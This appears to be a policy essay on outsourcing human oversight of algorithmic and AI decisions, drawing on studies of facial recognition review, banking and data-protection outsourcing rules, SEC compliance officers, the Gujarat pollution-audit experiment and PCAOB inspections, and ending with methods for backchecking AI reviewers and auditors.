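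In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022), of the University of Michigan, argues that laws require human overseers to do something they can't. Green surveyed 41 policy documents, of which 20 restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies required. Police in London judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overruled risk scores, but frequently to detain people whom the tool had recommended for release. Explaining an algorithm's output did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more.

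Overruling a model can add more errors than it removes, as the benefits office shows. Suppose a reviewer cancels 40% of the 300 wrong flags and 15% of the 900 correct ones. That removes 120 errors and adds 135, so the week's total rises from 300 to 315. The review might still be worthwhile, since stopping a rightful payment can do more harm than continuing an overpayment, but the office would need to know both percentages to tell.

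Green also claims that ineffective oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed the people who had used it, as did representatives of the three companies behind it. Green holds that the chief and the companies were more responsible, because they had chosen to put such a system into use. If officials do not trust an algorithm to decide alone, adding a reviewer gives them little reason to trust it. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that an algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it.

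Green defines human oversight as covering only judgement at the moment of a particular decision. The argument therefore applies to live review and gives little reason to doubt audits, which could supply some of the evidence Green wants agencies to publish. Much of the research also concerned risk scores and facial recognition. Review probably gets harder as AI improves, because reviewers have to find rarer mistakes in work that is often better than their own.

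Hiring a contractor gives the client somebody else to blame. The client can announce that it has dismissed the firm responsible for checking the model's decisions, and keep using the model. Elish's cases are not about contracting, but one from content moderation, which the IT services company Cognizant used to do for Meta, comes closer. According to Ahmad (2026), in *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy*, Meta controlled the work closely through its own software and algorithmic management. When the working conditions at a Cognizant centre in Arizona became public, the bad publicity hurt Cognizant and contributed to its decision to leave the project in 2020. The publicity concerned the treatment of workers, not whether the moderators' decisions were right, but the case shows that a contractor can suffer for work that its client largely controls.

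Cognizant's exit also suggests a counterargument. A large firm can refuse bad terms, demand the power to stop a system, or walk away, which are all hard for a single employee to do. This counterargument is incomplete, because similar subcontractors took over the moderation project. Green also accepts that live review can improve, and cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

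Field trials would undermine this argument if they showed that reviewers with ordinary workloads prevent more harm than they cause when they overrule a system. A comparison of past failures would also undermine it if organisations that used contractors paid fines, lost managers or withdrew systems as often as those that used their own staff, since contracting would then not have moved the blame. The EU's AI Act leaves its duties with the provider and deployer, which should help keep fines with them, but Elish is concerned with public blame, which can fall on somebody the law does not hold liable.

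### Knowledge that drains away

People who review decisions learn to recognise wrong ones. A caseworker who has cancelled fifty flags over blank addresses knows that the model misreads them and which shelters to phone. Once a contractor does the reviewing, its staff, rather than the office's, gain this knowledge. This hardly matters while the office still employs people who used to do the job, but if a fifth of them leave each year, only about a third remain after five years. By then, the office may be unable to choose realistic errors to plant as tests or recognise a poor report. It could still replace the contractor, but would not know what to require of the next one.

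Financial regulators have a similar concern and have rules against "empty shell" firms. The argument is separate from whether contractors know enough about the client's cases, because relying on even an excellent contractor could leave the client unable to judge the quality of its work.

Handing work to another firm could erode the client's skills, much as automation can erode a pilot's. Elish cites research showing that people lose skills when automation takes over a task, and notes that lack of practice may have been a main reason the Air France pilots failed to recover from the stall. Pilots at least remain in the cockpit, whereas a client's staff may never see a disputed file again. The study of fraud in Australia and New Zealand, which favoured keeping part of internal audit in-house, is consistent with this loss of skill but did not measure what staff knew.

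Subcontracting chains also make it harder to see who decides what. Silva reports in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediary companies for data work such as labelling. Ahmad writes that workers in these chains often do not know which global company they are working for or who controls their work. Non-disclosure agreements help keep this information from them. Arends (2026) describes in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* a worker in Kenya whose employer, the outsourcing firm Sama, tracked her attendance with one system while Meta tracked her productivity and bathroom breaks with another.

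A reviewer in such a chain who noticed a recurring fault might not know whom to tell. The company at the top might learn how many items the reviewer had processed but not hear about the fault. Ahmad adds that existing laws on supply-chain due diligence apply only partly to AI companies and have reached only direct suppliers, so a client may have little legal reason to check suppliers further down the chain.

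Ahmad writes about the power of workers, and much of the work is labelling data, which is not oversight. The essay also complicates the claim that contracting out weakens control, because Meta kept a great deal of control over its contractors and could direct the pace and method of their work from a distance. Ahmad does not address the separate question of whether Meta could still judge the moderators' decisions.

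Contracting makes this loss more likely because the workers who learn from the job are employed by another company, and the client can lose access to what they know when the contract ends. Meta ended its contract with Sama, which led to more than 1,000 redundancies in Kenya. When Cognizant left content moderation, it transferred much of its workforce in Hyderabad to another subcontractor, so some of what those moderators had learned probably survived, but at the new contractor rather than at Meta.

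Clients can reply that they often had little of this knowledge to lose. A small office that never employed anyone who could test a model for bias loses no skill by hiring a firm to do it, and may learn from that firm. To maintain knowledge of its own cases, the office could keep reviewing a sample. Fifty flags a week at 20 minutes each would take about 17 hours, less than half of one full-time job. About a dozen of those flags would be wrong, enough to keep a caseworker familiar with how the model fails. The office could also compare the caseworker's answers with the firm's.

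Researchers could test the argument by following organisations for several years after they contract out a review. Each year, they would give the remaining staff two sets of files, one reviewed well and one reviewed carelessly, and ask which was which. If after five years these staff could still tell the sets apart as reliably as staff at organisations that had kept the work, they would not have lost the knowledge needed to judge a review.

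## The case for hiring out the work and keeping the responsibility

Since long before AI, bank supervisors and data-protection regulators have let organisations hire out tasks on two conditions. The organisation must stay answerable for the result, which is called retained responsibility, and it must keep enough skill to supervise the contractor. On this view, the benefits office may pay a firm to review its 1,200 weekly flags, but someone at the office must be able to tell good reviewing from bad, and the office must still answer for payments stopped because the firm missed a wrong flag.

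Keeping responsibility gives the office a motive to choose and supervise its contractor carefully, but the strength of that motive depends on enforcement. Suppose careful supervision costs €60,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious failure from 20% to 5%, and the office pays a €1 million fine for any failure the authorities discover. If they discover one failure in twenty, supervision saves the office only €7,500 a year in expected fines (0.15 × 0.05 × €1 million). Supervision pays for itself only if they discover at least 40% of failures. This calculation leaves out the claimants' losses, which the office will consider only if it cares about them for other reasons.

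Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than keeping a human in the loop. That is a reasonable response to the evidence that reviewers often miss a system's errors. But holding a manager accountable does not by itself catch a wrong flag, so someone still has to check the flags, and the manager has to know whether they were checked properly.

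### The banking and data-protection rules

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards for banks and their supervisors in the EU, issued its guidelines on outsourcing in 2019. According to *EBA publishes revised Guidelines on outsourcing arrangements*, the people who run a bank remain responsible for all its activities at all times. They must provide enough resources to oversee its contractors, and they must not let the bank become an "empty shell" without the substance that justified its licence.

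According to Noerr's *EBA publishes revised Guidelines on Outsourcing Arrangements*, a law firm's commentary, the guidelines ban a bank outright only from delegating its management's responsibility and from hollowing itself out. It may contract out almost anything else if it follows the rules. These are stricter for "critical or important" functions, whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with its licence. The operational work of compliance and internal audit normally falls into this category, so a bank that hires out this oversight normally has to meet the stricter rules.

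For a critical function, the bank must be able to move the work to another provider, take it back or stop the activity that depends on it. The benefits office can't stop paying benefits, but it could switch off the risk model and go back to checking claims by hand, though only if it still employed people who could do that. Without them, it would have to keep using the model even after learning that its reviewers were useless.

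The guidelines also limit how far a bank may rely on a provider's certificates and audit reports. The bank can use them, but for critical functions it should not rely on them alone over time.

The guidelines are vaguer about how much skill is enough. Noerr notes that how much substance is sufficient depends on the institution. Draft successor guidelines keep both bans and apply them in proportion to a firm's size, complexity and risk, according to TLT's *Overview of new proposed draft EBA guidelines*. The draft leaves information technology to a separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. A bank that bought an AI model from one company and hired another to review the model's decisions might therefore have to supervise the two companies under different rules.

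This flexibility is sensible, because a village savings bank doesn't need the staff of a multinational. But it also means a bank can deceive itself, because it's easier to check that there is a signed contract and a named manager than to check whether that manager would recognise a bad report.

Data-protection law applies the same principle to the data protection officer, who advises an organisation on the law, monitors whether it complies and deals with the regulator. Article 37(6) of the GDPR allows the officer to be an employee or to work under a service contract. In either case, the organisation remains responsible for complying.

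Article 38 adds protections that many contracts for AI oversight lack. The organisation must involve the officer early in all data-protection matters and give the officer the necessary resources and access to data. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

These provisions address several of the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues describe. Access to data helps the officer recognise a problem, and protection from punishment removes one reason to ignore it. But under the GDPR the officer can only advise and cannot halt a system. The protection may also be weaker in practice for a contractor. A client who dislikes an external officer's advice can let a one-year contract expire and say another firm was cheaper, and the officer would struggle to prove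 the real reason.

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act also places the duty of oversight on the deployer, but it has no equivalent of the GDPR's ban on penalising the data protection officer.

### Outsourced compliance officers in American finance

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has examined how well outsourced compliance works. American investment advisers and funds must designate a chief compliance officer to administer their policies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *OCIE releases risk alert on investment advisers and funds* (2015). Many small firms have too little compliance work for a full-time officer, so they hire one from outside who also serves other firms.

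In November 2015, the SEC's examinations office published a risk alert, a notice about problems its staff had seen, on outsourced chief compliance officers. It drew on nearly 20 examinations, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Exam Staff Shares Observations on Outsourced Chief Compliance Officers*. The examiners considered whether each officer had enough authority and resources, whether the compliance programme could prevent and detect violations, and whether the firm took compliance seriously.

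Morrison & Foerster's *OCIE Cautions Advisers About Outsourcing Compliance Activities* reports that the examiners found outsourced programmes generally effective, though some had room for improvement. In the better arrangements, the officer talked to the firm's staff regularly and often in person, understood both its business and the regulations, and had the firm's support and access to its records.

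The officers' annual compliance reviews described the firm's actual practices more accurately when the officers could obtain any document they wanted than when they depended on the firm to choose the documents. Letting the firm choose can cause trouble even if the firm is honest. If the benefits office sends its contractor a sample of "typical" cancelled flags, it may leave out the strange ones, which are the most likely to reveal a new fault.

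Some officers sent standard questionnaires that did not fit the firm's business. Firms sometimes gave wrong or inconsistent answers, and the officer did not know enough about the firm to notice and ask again. The questionnaire then went into the file as evidence that someone had assessed the risks.

The same could easily happen with AI. Suppose an outside compliance officer asks the benefits office whether its model uses information about vulnerable people. The office answers no because the model has no field for vulnerability, but the model still flags claimants whose addresses are secret. An officer who had spent a day with the caseworkers would have a fair chance of asking about blank fields, while one who had only the questionnaire would have no reason to.

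Some officers seldom came to the office and did little while they were there. As a result, they knew less, staff saw less of them, and they had less influence over whether people followed the rules. An employee with a small worry might mention it to someone she sees every week, but is unlikely to write to a stranger about it.

The time between visits also limits how quickly an officer can discover a fault that nobody reports. If a model starts flagging a dozen blank addresses a week just after a quarterly visit, about 150 claimants could lose payments before the next one. With monthly visits, the number would be about 50. An officer with live access to the logs might notice in the first week if someone was already counting blank addresses.

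The SEC's staff considered an adviser ultimately responsible for the quality of its compliance programme even if it hired an outside compliance officer, according to Regulatory Compliance Watch's *Examinations of Advisers and Funds that Outsource their CCOs*. The firm therefore has to notice when its officer is sending the wrong questionnaire. This is hard for a small firm, which may have hired the officer because nobody there knew what to ask.

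The alert is useful evidence because the examiners looked at the arrangements directly instead of asking the firms how they were doing. But they did not report a matching group of firms with in-house officers, so their findings can't show whether outsourcing made compliance worse. They also could not separate the effect of the officer's visits from the effect of the firm's attitude. A firm that takes compliance seriously will probably invite its officer in more often and also break fewer rules, and extra visits to a careless firm might achieve little.

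The findings probably apply to the parts of AI oversight that depend on knowing an organisation, such as spotting a false answer on a form. They are weaker evidence about technical faults. An investment adviser generally holds its own records and can give its officer access to them, but a deployer may have to get the model's full logs or test results from the supplier before its contractor can see them.

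### External data protection officers in Europe

European regulators carried out a much larger investigation of data protection officers, both employees and contractors. The European Data Protection Board's *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) reports that 25 authorities analysed more than 17,000 replies from organisations and officers.

The Board, which brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, considered the results encouraging. According to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024), most officers said they had the necessary skills and knowledge, received training, had clear tasks and could act independently. But the Board also found that some officers lacked resources or training, some had conflicting duties, and some did not report to the highest level of management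 as the law requires.

These answers support the claim that an organisation can give an adviser protected independence. However, they are the officers' own accounts, and an officer who has never told a client to abandon a profitable project may sincerely feel independent without knowing how the client would react. The majority also includes both contractors and employees, so we can't tell whether contractors are as independent as employees or have as much time.

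Time is likely to be the harder problem for contractors. An external officer who works 1,600 hours a year for 40 clients has 40 hours for each, or about 46 minutes a week. That might be plenty for a dentist's surgery that rarely changes its data handling. It would not be enough for a city that introduces several AI systems a year, because the officer would have to understand each one before advising on it. A client may sign a contract for an expert without learning how many other clients the expert has.

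Hiring an outside data protection officer can help avoid one kind of conflict of interest. An employee who is both the data protection officer and the head of IT has to judge systems that he chose. An outside officer doesn't have this conflict unless the officer's firm also sells the client software or consulting, which the client can ask about and forbid. It's harder to remove the officer's interest in having the contract renewed.

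The officers' answers also do not show how often their advice prevented harm. For an AI system, a regulator could ask the officer for the last three objections they raised, then ask the client what it changed in response. This would test the officer's influence more directly than asking whether they feel independent.

### Whether financial firms keep enough skill

The regulators' position assumes that an organisation can buy a service and still understand it well enough to supervise it. The Bank of England's survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. The Bank ran it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets.

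Financial News' *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that only 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they had bought from third parties, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contractual arrangements. If the same firms answered both questions, at least 5% both relied on the vendor and reported deep knowledge, because 24% and 81% add up to 105%. A firm can therefore rely on a vendor and still report knowing the system well, but most of these firms seem to have relied on the vendor without that knowledge.

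Third-party systems made up 39% of all the AI systems firms reported, but 53% of those they rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024. So firms increasingly depend on outsiders for the systems where a failure would matter most. Firms may understand these systems better than the others they buy, since a bank has more reason to study a model that prices its loans than one that drafts its emails, but the overall figure of 24% doesn't show whether they do.

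The survey probably overrepresents some firms and leaves out others. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 105 of the 196 respondents completed the full version, and the regulators cautioned that changes in who responded limit comparisons with earlier years. Firms also judged for themselves whether they had "deep knowledge", so the real share is lower than 24% if they overstated it.

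Other evidence from UK finance supports this. In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. Tom Mutton, a Bank official, told a UK Parliament committee that one of the Bank's concerns was whether managers understood the models, perhaps particularly those from third parties. The FCA discussed technology risks with around 140 firms during 2025 and, according to MLex (2026), concluded that firms find it a "challenge" to assess whether AI activities led by their suppliers fit their own risk frameworks.

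A buyer may not be allowed to see what it needs to understand about an AI system. In the 2026 survey, 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on using third-party AI. The most common governance difficulty, chosen by 54%, was applying model risk management principles to vendors' models. Under these principles, a bank should list its models, test them independently and keep checking how they perform. A bank can't fully test a model if the vendor won't explain how it works or what data went into it.

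A bank that understands a model today may not understand next month's version. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a forum of public and private experts, note that most uses of AI involve several connected models and components, and that models can change independently. A contract can require the vendor to announce changes in advance, but the bank still needs someone who can tell whether a change matters.

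Defenders of the regulators' position can reply that supervision does not require deep knowledge. A restaurant owner can judge a chef without being able to cook. A lender could test a bought-in model on old loans whose outcomes it knows, compare error rates between groups of customers and investigate complaints. The benefits office could plant wrong flags without knowing the model's code. These checks require good records and staff who can recognise a correct decision, and an organisation is more likely to have those than to have machine-learning experts.

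This reply is persuasive in principle, but many firms don't appear to be doing the work it requires. DIGIT reports that 94% of respondents to the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. These figures include AI systems that firms built themselves. Still, a firm that neither understands a model it bought nor monitors its results has kept only the legal responsibility.

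The survey concerns suppliers of AI, and a firm that reviews AI decisions might be easier to supervise. A bank's lending staff who know nothing about neural networks may still be able to reread fifty loan applications and see whether the reviewers judged them well. But an organisation that doesn't understand its model has a particular reason to hire an outside overseer, and it would then depend on the vendor's account of the model and the contractor's account of the vendor. If one company sold both the model and the oversight, the client would have nobody else to challenge that company's claims.

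A firm's skill may also matter less when it has little bargaining power. DIGIT reports that three providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships in the survey. A small insurer's expert could spot a dangerous clause, but the insurer might still have to accept it or do without the service.

British regulators have begun to supervise some of these suppliers directly. The Treasury has designated parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as "critical third parties", and regulators were due to start overseeing them on 13 July 2026, according to Financial News. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, pointed out that a single failure can spread across the financial system when thousands of firms use the same providers. Regulators are overseeing resilience, so they might find that a cloud service was likely to fail, but they would not find that a lending model was rejecting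 the wrong people. Firms remain responsible for their own checks on suppliers.

Small firms could share the cost of those checks. The EBA's guidelines allow clients of the same provider to organise a joint audit. Ten insurers that use the same claims model could hire one specialist to test it, and together they might persuade the vendor to open its records. Each insurer would still need someone to work out what the report meant for its own customers.

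## Do auditors report faults when the audited firm pays them?

Even a client with skilled staff depends on its contractor to report the faults the contractor finds. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to leave some faults out, and the audited organisation (the auditee) may prefer an auditor who does. The best evidence comes from pollution and factory audits, where researchers have compared large numbers of reports written under different terms. In the Indian state of Gujarat, they also compared the reports with independent measurements.

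### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, Gujarat began requiring plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, and the report went to both the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The written rules were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an audit firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

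The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. At those prices, auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

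The researchers worked with the regulator to test different terms. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
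- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements, called backchecks, were unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

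Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not know their work might be checked. These auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but in the backchecks 59% did.

Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. A plant that narrowly complies attracts little attention. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, perhaps because writing down a number just under the limit cost less than measuring. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the old system falsely showed compliance.

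The new system reduced these false reports by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) below that of the other plants. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

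The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. More honest reports therefore mattered most to plants at risk of severe penalties.

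### Why the terms of hire mattered

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second). Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' reports across the two groups of plants and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied when it worked under the new system. This suggests that the new system did not produce better reports simply by attracting more honest auditors.

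These auditors were contractors throughout, so the terms of hire changed how honestly they reported. This counts against both the idea that outsiders are honest because they are outsiders and the idea that contractors will always write whatever the client wants. Replacing a dishonest audit firm may therefore achieve little if its successor works under the same terms.

The 18-point difference comes from comparing reports with each other. In a smaller sample, the researchers compared the same firms' readings with backchecks. The new terms again seemed to make the readings more accurate, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

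The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant under the new system received all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors could collect a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked their readings. Backchecks would give them only a weak reason to be honest if plants could still choose lenient auditors. Even a randomly assigned auditor would be tempted to skip measurements if the fee did not cover them.

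There is weaker evidence for two of the parts, accuracy pay and backchecks. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new system, with no similar jump at other plants. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after one of their plants had been backchecked. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else may explain the changes.

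An Italian reform provides some evidence on random assignment alone. Mayors used to choose the auditors who reviewed their towns' budgets. A 2011 law replaced the mayor's choice with a random draw, which took effect in each town when its auditor's term expired, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that switched early with towns that had not yet switched. Towns with randomly drawn auditors spent 9% more on repaying debt and had 8% larger budget surpluses, largely because they collected more property tax.

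The prospect of reappointment may have been part of the problem. Before the reform, 57% of auditors were reappointed for a second term, and afterwards almost none were. The reform had a larger effect in towns where the last auditor the town chose was in a first term and could still be reappointed. A contractor that oversees AI decisions and hopes to have its contract renewed is in much the same position.

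However, Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, and better finances do not prove that the auditors' reports became more truthful. The auditors also advised on budgets, so they could improve a town's finances without reporting any faults. The draw also brought in many new auditors and often sent them to towns far from home. A later version of the study found that the reform worked better with more expert auditors, so a lottery that ignores skill could lose some of the benefit of independence.

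Such reforms can be hard to keep in place. Large Italian towns regained the power to appoint the heads of their audit committees in 2019. Gujarat has kept random assignment, and according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software has matched auditors with plants across the state since March 2015. The plants still pay for the audit, but the price is fixed and they can no longer choose the auditor.

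India's national audit rules of 2025 only partly separate auditors from the firms they audit. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules provide for random assignment of auditors and bar those with financial or family ties to a project. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors themselves, and that the rules leave payment to be set by later government guidelines.

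### Who pays for factory audits

Clothing brands and other buyers often have auditors check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, pay below the minimum wage and blocked fire exits, and reported 6.5 per audit on average.

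Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They reported 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Teams with more training in audit skills reported more violations, about one more per audit when the best-trained member had taken seven extra courses. A postgraduate degree made no clear difference.

The study compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between good and bad factories cannot explain these results. Buyers nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that they did not base that choice on a factory's record.

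But Short and colleagues counted reported violations and had no independent measure of actual violations. Suppose a returning auditor reports six violations where a newcomer would report seven. The returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers, or may be looking only where there were problems last time. Or the newcomer may be mistaking a harmless local practice for a violation. The study had no backchecks, which could have helped distinguish these explanations.

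The 8% difference looks small next to the false reporting in Gujarat. The two figures measure different things, but the gap may also reflect who chose the auditor. A Gujarat plant could pick an auditor known for leniency, while in the factory audits the buyer usually ran the process and wanted the information, even when the factory paid. If this explains the gap, an AI company that pays its auditor but cannot choose it is a smaller problem than one that both pays and chooses.

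A missing first-aid kit and a locked emergency exit also each count as one violation, though overlooking the locked exit could be far more serious. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows that clearly violated the standard.

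Money has a similar influence on credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia on companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

### When a regulator checks the auditors

American companies also pay their auditors, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a selection of the audits. Its inspectors look for cases where an auditor approved a company's accounts or financial controls without enough evidence. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that inspectors found such deficiencies in 26% of the inspected audits by the four largest firms in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The next two largest firms had rates of 34%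 and 33% in 2025.

These rates do not describe all audits, because the inspectors mostly choose ones they consider risky. They also do not measure how often companies' accounts were wrong. In its inspection report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) notes that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts contain a serious error. The inspectors check whether the auditor did enough work, whereas the Gujarat backchecks repeated the auditors' measurements.

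The recent fall could mean that inspections improve audits even when the audited firm pays the auditor. But Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* puts the rate for the four largest firms at only 12% in 2020, so several years of inspections did not produce steady improvement.

The inspectors may also have become more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) points out that the SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can also challenge draft findings privately before the board publishes its reports. The article estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that random variation caused the latest fall. This makes luck an unlikely explanation but doesn't show that inspectors became more lenient, which the article acknowledges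 is speculative. EY, one of the four firms, attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the law keeps most of the inspection process secret. Duflo and colleagues raised a related concern that backcheckers in Gujarat might eventually collude with the auditors. Anyone who checks AI auditors would need some checking too, for example by a second body that occasionally repeats a few of the backchecks.

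### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat results apply most directly when an organisation pays for a report that someone else will rely on. The plants wanted to appear compliant, and the regulator needed to know whether they were. An AI company that hires an auditor to reassure customers or a regulator has a similar conflict of interest, which is why proposals for auditing AI developers include rules on auditor independence.

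Payment is less of a problem when the client itself wants to know the truth. If the benefits office hires reviewers because it is worried about wrongly stopping payments people are entitled to, it has no reason to prefer a firm that misses wrong flags. But if it mainly needs the review to satisfy a court, a firm that finds few problems would be more convenient.

An AI audit is also harder to repeat than a pollution reading. Gujarat's regulator could measure the same chimney again and compare the result with a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre. Many AI failures have no agreed measure. To judge whether a benefits model is fair, one auditor might compare how often it flags people in different groups, while another might compare how often those flags are wrong. If their pay depended on agreeing, each would have a reason to guess the other's answer.

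A contract can reduce this problem by giving the auditor a narrower question to answer, such as what share of flagged claims with a blank address were wrong in March. Two teams with the same files should reach similar answers, and any large gap should be explained. But a narrower question could miss the most important faults, so the auditor should still be free to report other problems.

Another difference is that the Gujarat auditors used standard methods and could have taken accurate readings if they had done the work, while an AI auditor may work hard and still miss a fault. Paying auditors for accuracy gives them a reason to look more carefully and report what they find, but it does not by itself give them the skill to find faults. If several auditors examined the same model and only one missed an obvious fault, the client would have reason to question that auditor's work. If they all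 missed it, the more likely problem would be their methods or their access to the system.

### How to backcheck an AI reviewer or auditor

One kind of backcheck is a repeat review by a second team. Suppose the benefits office's contractor catches 225 of the 300 wrong flags each week and confirms all 900 correct ones, so that 75 of the 975 flags it confirms are wrong. A second team could recheck 50 of the confirmed flags each week, chosen at random and without seeing the contractor's notes. It should find about four wrong ones a week, or about 15 in four weeks. If the second team also misses a quarter of the wrong flags, it will find only 11 or 12 in four weeks, and the office will underestimate how many wrong flags the contractor confirms.

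The office's own staff might review 50 flags a week to maintain their knowledge. Those reviews could also serve as these backchecks, as long as the contractor does not know in advance which flags the staff will choose.

Planted errors, which the office uses under the strong contract, are another option. Duflo and colleagues cite Rahman's theoretical proposal for a similar contract, in which the employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the worker reports it. The researchers considered backchecks a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution levels already varied on their own.

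To test an AI reviewer, the office could plant fictitious claims so that no real person loses money. It would need to plant enough of them to estimate the catch rate usefully. If reviewers catch 15 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%. If they catch 60 out of 80 over four weeks, the range narrows to about 64% to 84%.

Someone could test an auditor of a whole model in the same way, by inserting a known fault into a copy of the model. The copy might, for example, score claims with blank addresses as riskier than otherwise identical claims. An auditor with the access and time promised in the contract should find and report this. The audited firm should not plant the fault unsupervised, because a firm that wanted a favourable report could choose a fault that is easy to find or tell the auditor where to look.

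Planted errors test only for faults that somebody has already thought of. Nobody at the benefits office would have planted a blank address before learning that blank addresses caused trouble. A second team might discover that fault, especially if it used a different manual from the first team. An office that could afford both methods would learn more by combining them.

Rerunning an auditor's tests is a third option, but it requires a saved copy of the model, because the company may have changed the live version. AI models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so a single failed attempt to reproduce a fault proves little. Suppose an auditor reports harmful answers in 2% of tests and a second team finds them in 5%. Chance could easily explain the difference if each ran 100 tests, but would be very unlikely to if each ran 1,000.

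A backcheck deters dishonesty only if the auditor's expected penalty exceeds the gain from a false report. Suppose a lenient report would bring an auditor €10,000 in future work. If the client backchecks 20% of reports and always detects a false one, the auditor must stand to lose more than €50,000 if caught (€10,000 ÷ 0.2). If the backcheck detects only half of false reports, because the fault is hard to reproduce, that loss must exceed €100,000, or the client must backcheck 40% of reports to keep the threshold at €50,000. So the harder an AI fault is to measure, the more the client must spend on checking, or the larger the penalty must be, to keep auditors honest.

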